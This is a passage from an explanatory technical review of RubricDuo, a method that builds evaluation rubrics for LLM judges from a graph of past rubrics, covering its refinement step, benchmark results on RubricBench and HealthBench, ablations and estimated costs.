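The dinner comes second because it shares words such as "total" with the request, although its subject is different. With k = 0, first place would be worth twice as much as second. With k = 60, it is worth only 1.6% more, so an item that ranks fairly high in both rankings beats one that ranks first in one and low in the other. For example, ranks of 5 and 5 give 0.0308, while ranks of 1 and 30 give 0.0275.

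The exact value of k hardly matters. When Cormack and colleagues merged 30 rankings, a standard measure of search quality stayed between 0.212 and 0.215 for every k they tried from 10 to 100. The best single ranking scored 0.202. RubricDuo merges only two rankings, so it may gain less.

The model then writes a draft rubric from the query, the selected concepts and the complete rubrics of the top-ranked past queries. It uses the complete rubrics as examples of how criteria can together cover a whole task, and the concepts as a reminder of which requirements apply to this query.

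### Refining each criterion

In the second step, RubricDuo revises the draft one criterion at a time. The model matches each draft criterion to the selected shared concepts, and the software collects the past criteria linked to those concepts. The software then ranks these past criteria by similarity to the draft criterion, again using both searches and rank fusion. The model receives the best matches with their original queries and rewrites the draft criterion, using only the details that apply.

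Suppose the draft for the hotel request includes the criterion "The hotel costs no more than $300." The software finds the restaurant criterion and the one about taxable charges under "budget compliance". The model should keep the requirement that a total include every mandatory charge and drop the 18% and the party of six. The refined criterion would require a total of at most $300 for both nights, including all mandatory fees and the tax on every taxable charge.

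This can change the verdict. For example, suppose a room costs $120 a night, with a compulsory fee of $15 a night and a 12% tax. Two nights cost $240, or $270 with the fees. The total is $298.80 if only the room is taxable, so the hotel passes, but $302.40 if the fee is taxable too, so it fails.

The example makes the task look easier than it is, though. The user asked for taxes and mandatory fees to be included, so a model could write this criterion from the query alone. Past rubrics would help more if the user had written only "$300 for two nights".

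RubricDuo also doesn't exclude the misleading criterion. The nightly limit also concerns a budget, so it probably belongs to the same shared concept, and its wording is close enough to the draft to rank near the top. The drafting prompt probably includes the family-hotel rubric too. The model has to distinguish "a night" from "in total", with better criteria alongside to help.

A second weakness is that refinement produces one final criterion for each draft criterion. If the draft doesn't mention cost, RubricDuo never looks up past criteria about fees.

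### Results on two benchmarks

Deng and colleagues compared RubricDuo with RubricRAG, CaRG and a baseline that retrieves individual past criteria similar to the query. For RubricBench they used the same 917 stored and 230 test queries, and for HealthBench they stored 1,000 queries and tested on 255. Qwen3.7-flash wrote the rubrics and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash judged the responses. In the table, "matched" is the share of generated criteria that have a human counterpart, and "covered" is the share of human criteria that the generated rubric contains. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

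| Source of the rubric | RubricBench: matched | Covered | Judge accuracy | HealthBench: matched | Covered | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 41.2 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 29.5 | 15.4 | 40.0 |
| Similar past criteria | 38.5 | 39.3 | 47.2 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 43.0 |
| RubricRAG | 37.9 | 40.8 | 50.7 | 28.4 | 26.7 | 47.6 |
| CaRG | 37.7 | 36.2 | 50.9 | 29.7 | 15.4 | 41.3 |
| RubricDuo | 43.8 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 23.5 | 52.0 |
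| Human | – | – | 75.1 | – | – | 56.1 |

RubricDuo leads to the most accurate judging on both benchmarks. On RubricBench, accuracy rises from 47.08% with rubrics written from the query alone to 53.34%, which closes

(53.34 − 47.08) / (75.11 − 47.08) = 22%

of the gap to human rubrics. Tossing a coin would get 50%, so RubricDuo only moves the judge from slightly worse than chance to slightly better. That is less damning than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues picked pairs in which the worse response looks better. But most of the gap remains, and it doesn't come from weak judges alone. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge 100 of the pairs, they were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with generated ones.

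RubricDuo's lead over the other systems is also small. It beats CaRG by 2.5 percentage points, or about six of the 230 test queries. If we guess that the two systems lead to different verdicts on 30% of the pairs, the standard error of this lead is about √(0.30/230), or 3.6 points. The lead over query-only rubrics, about 14 queries, is more convincing but still less than two standard errors.

On HealthBench, RubricDuo seems to close three-quarters of the gap, but the human rubrics' own result is low there. *Rubricon* reports that physicians' answers, which this test counts as the better ones, don't score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics. A generated rubric can therefore come close to the human result even if it is a much worse rubric.

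The HealthBench comparison may also be unfair to RubricRAG. CaRG writes criteria without points, so Deng and colleagues had a language model assign new points to every automatic system's criteria. In Dhole and Agichtein's version, RubricRAG learns from physicians' examples how many points to give, and reassigning the points removes that benefit. RubricRAG still covered more of the physicians' criteria than RubricDuo did.

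### Health questions with a general bank

A bank organised by requirement should be useful even when it contains nothing on the new subject. To test this, Deng and colleagues used the RubricBench bank, which holds general tasks such as chat and coding, to write rubrics for the HealthBench queries. Accuracy was 47.9% with RubricDuo, 44.8% with RubricRAG and 41.4% with the query alone.

So RubricDuo did about as well with general rubrics as RubricRAG did with 1,000 physician-written ones (47.6% accuracy). This is probably the best evidence for the approach, since a company entering a new field could start with the rubrics it already has. But relevant rubrics helped, raising RubricDuo's accuracy to 52.0%.

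The same test hints at how noisy the results are. Query-only rubrics don't use a bank, so their accuracy on HealthBench should be the same in both experiments. It was 40.0% in one and 41.4% in the other, a difference three times the standard deviation that Deng and colleagues report for either.

### What the graph adds

RubricDuo differs from RubricRAG mainly in that it refines its drafts and uses the graph to find past criteria. To separate the effects of these differences, Deng and colleagues ran the same drafting and refining steps on RubricBench without the graph. These "flat" versions draft from similar cases, then refine each criterion using the past criteria most similar to it.

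| Method | Match with human rubrics (F1) | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RubricRAG | 38.1 | 50.7 |
| Flat, single-vector search | 42.4 | 52.2 |
| Flat, both searches | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| RubricDuo | 43.6 | 53.3 |

F1 combines the "matched" and "covered" shares. The graph improves accuracy by 0.34 points over the better flat version, a difference of less than one query out of 230. Deng and colleagues attribute the improvement over earlier systems to how they organise past rubrics, but on this benchmark nearly all of it comes from refining a draft and using both searches.

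The graph might matter more when the useful criteria come from another subject, as in the hotel example. Deng and colleagues could have checked this in the transfer test, but they didn't report a flat version there. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the graph or the refinement explains the good result on health questions.

Refinement raised accuracy by 3.19 points, so the drafts alone reached about 50.2%, slightly below RubricRAG and CaRG. Deng and colleagues write that drafting with concepts already outperforms every baseline, but this is true only of the match with human rubrics, not of judging accuracy. The gain from refinement probably comes from the past criteria, because Zhang and colleagues found that revising rubrics repeatedly without new material made almost no difference. But putting similar past criteria straight into the prompt barely helped either, so they seem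 to become useful once the model has a specific draft criterion to compare them with.

RubricRAG led to more accurate judging than query-only rubrics in all five of Deng and colleagues' settings. This weakens their case against retrieving whole rubrics, because a developer usually cares more about accurate judging than about how closely rubrics match human ones. RubricRAG's rubrics matched human ones less well than query-only rubrics did in two settings, the main RubricBench test and the transfer test (where F1 was 17.8 against 19.0).

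### Newer models gain less

The remaining settings repeat the RubricBench test with an older and a newer model writing the rubrics. The table gives judge accuracy in percent:

| Model writing the rubrics | Query alone | RubricRAG | CaRG | RubricDuo | Gap to human rubrics closed by RubricDuo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-flash | 45.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 32% |
| Qwen3.7-flash | 47.1 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 53.3 | 22% |
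| Qwen3.8-flash | 54.9 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 | 5% |

RubricDuo beats query-only rubrics every time, but its lead falls from 9.5 points with the oldest model to 1.0 with the newest. The newest model may already produce much of what the bank supplies, and the bank may not contain what the model still misses. RubricDuo also made the rubrics more focused, raising the share of generated criteria that match a human-written criterion from 29% to 38%. That would help a person reading the rubric, even if it doesn't improve the judge's results.

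Methods that need no past rubrics may do at least as well. *Rubricon* tests draft criteria on sample responses from a strong and a weak model. It reached 59.8% on RubricBench, and three competitors reached 57.5% to 59.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with RubricDuo's because they involve different models and leave out pairs whose scores were close.

### What it costs

Deng and colleagues give no figures for cost, but the number of model calls can be estimated from the procedure. RubricRAG writes a rubric in one call. RubricDuo needs one call to work out what the user wants, one to select concepts and one to write the draft, then about two for each criterion. A rubric with ten criteria would take about 23 calls before the judge scores anything. The flat version needs roughly half as many.

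Building the graph takes more work, though a team does it only once. The 917 stored RubricBench rubrics have about five criteria each, or about 4,600 in total. If the average criterion gets two labels and each step is a separate call, the model makes nearly 15,000 calls before it starts grouping concepts. The graph adds less than one correct verdict in 230, so most developers would do better to skip it and keep the refinement.

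The human-written rubrics are likely to be the larger expense. Model-written ones, such as those in RubricHub, would be cheaper, but Deng and colleagues didn't test them. A compromise is to have experts correct a model's drafts. Lyu and colleagues had physicians do this for 7,034 medical questions and also choose the better of two answers to each. About three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round of revision. The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about $2.16 per question. At that price, a bank of 917 rubrics would cost about $2,000, but the physicians earned only $24 an hour, and experts in many countries would charge several times that.
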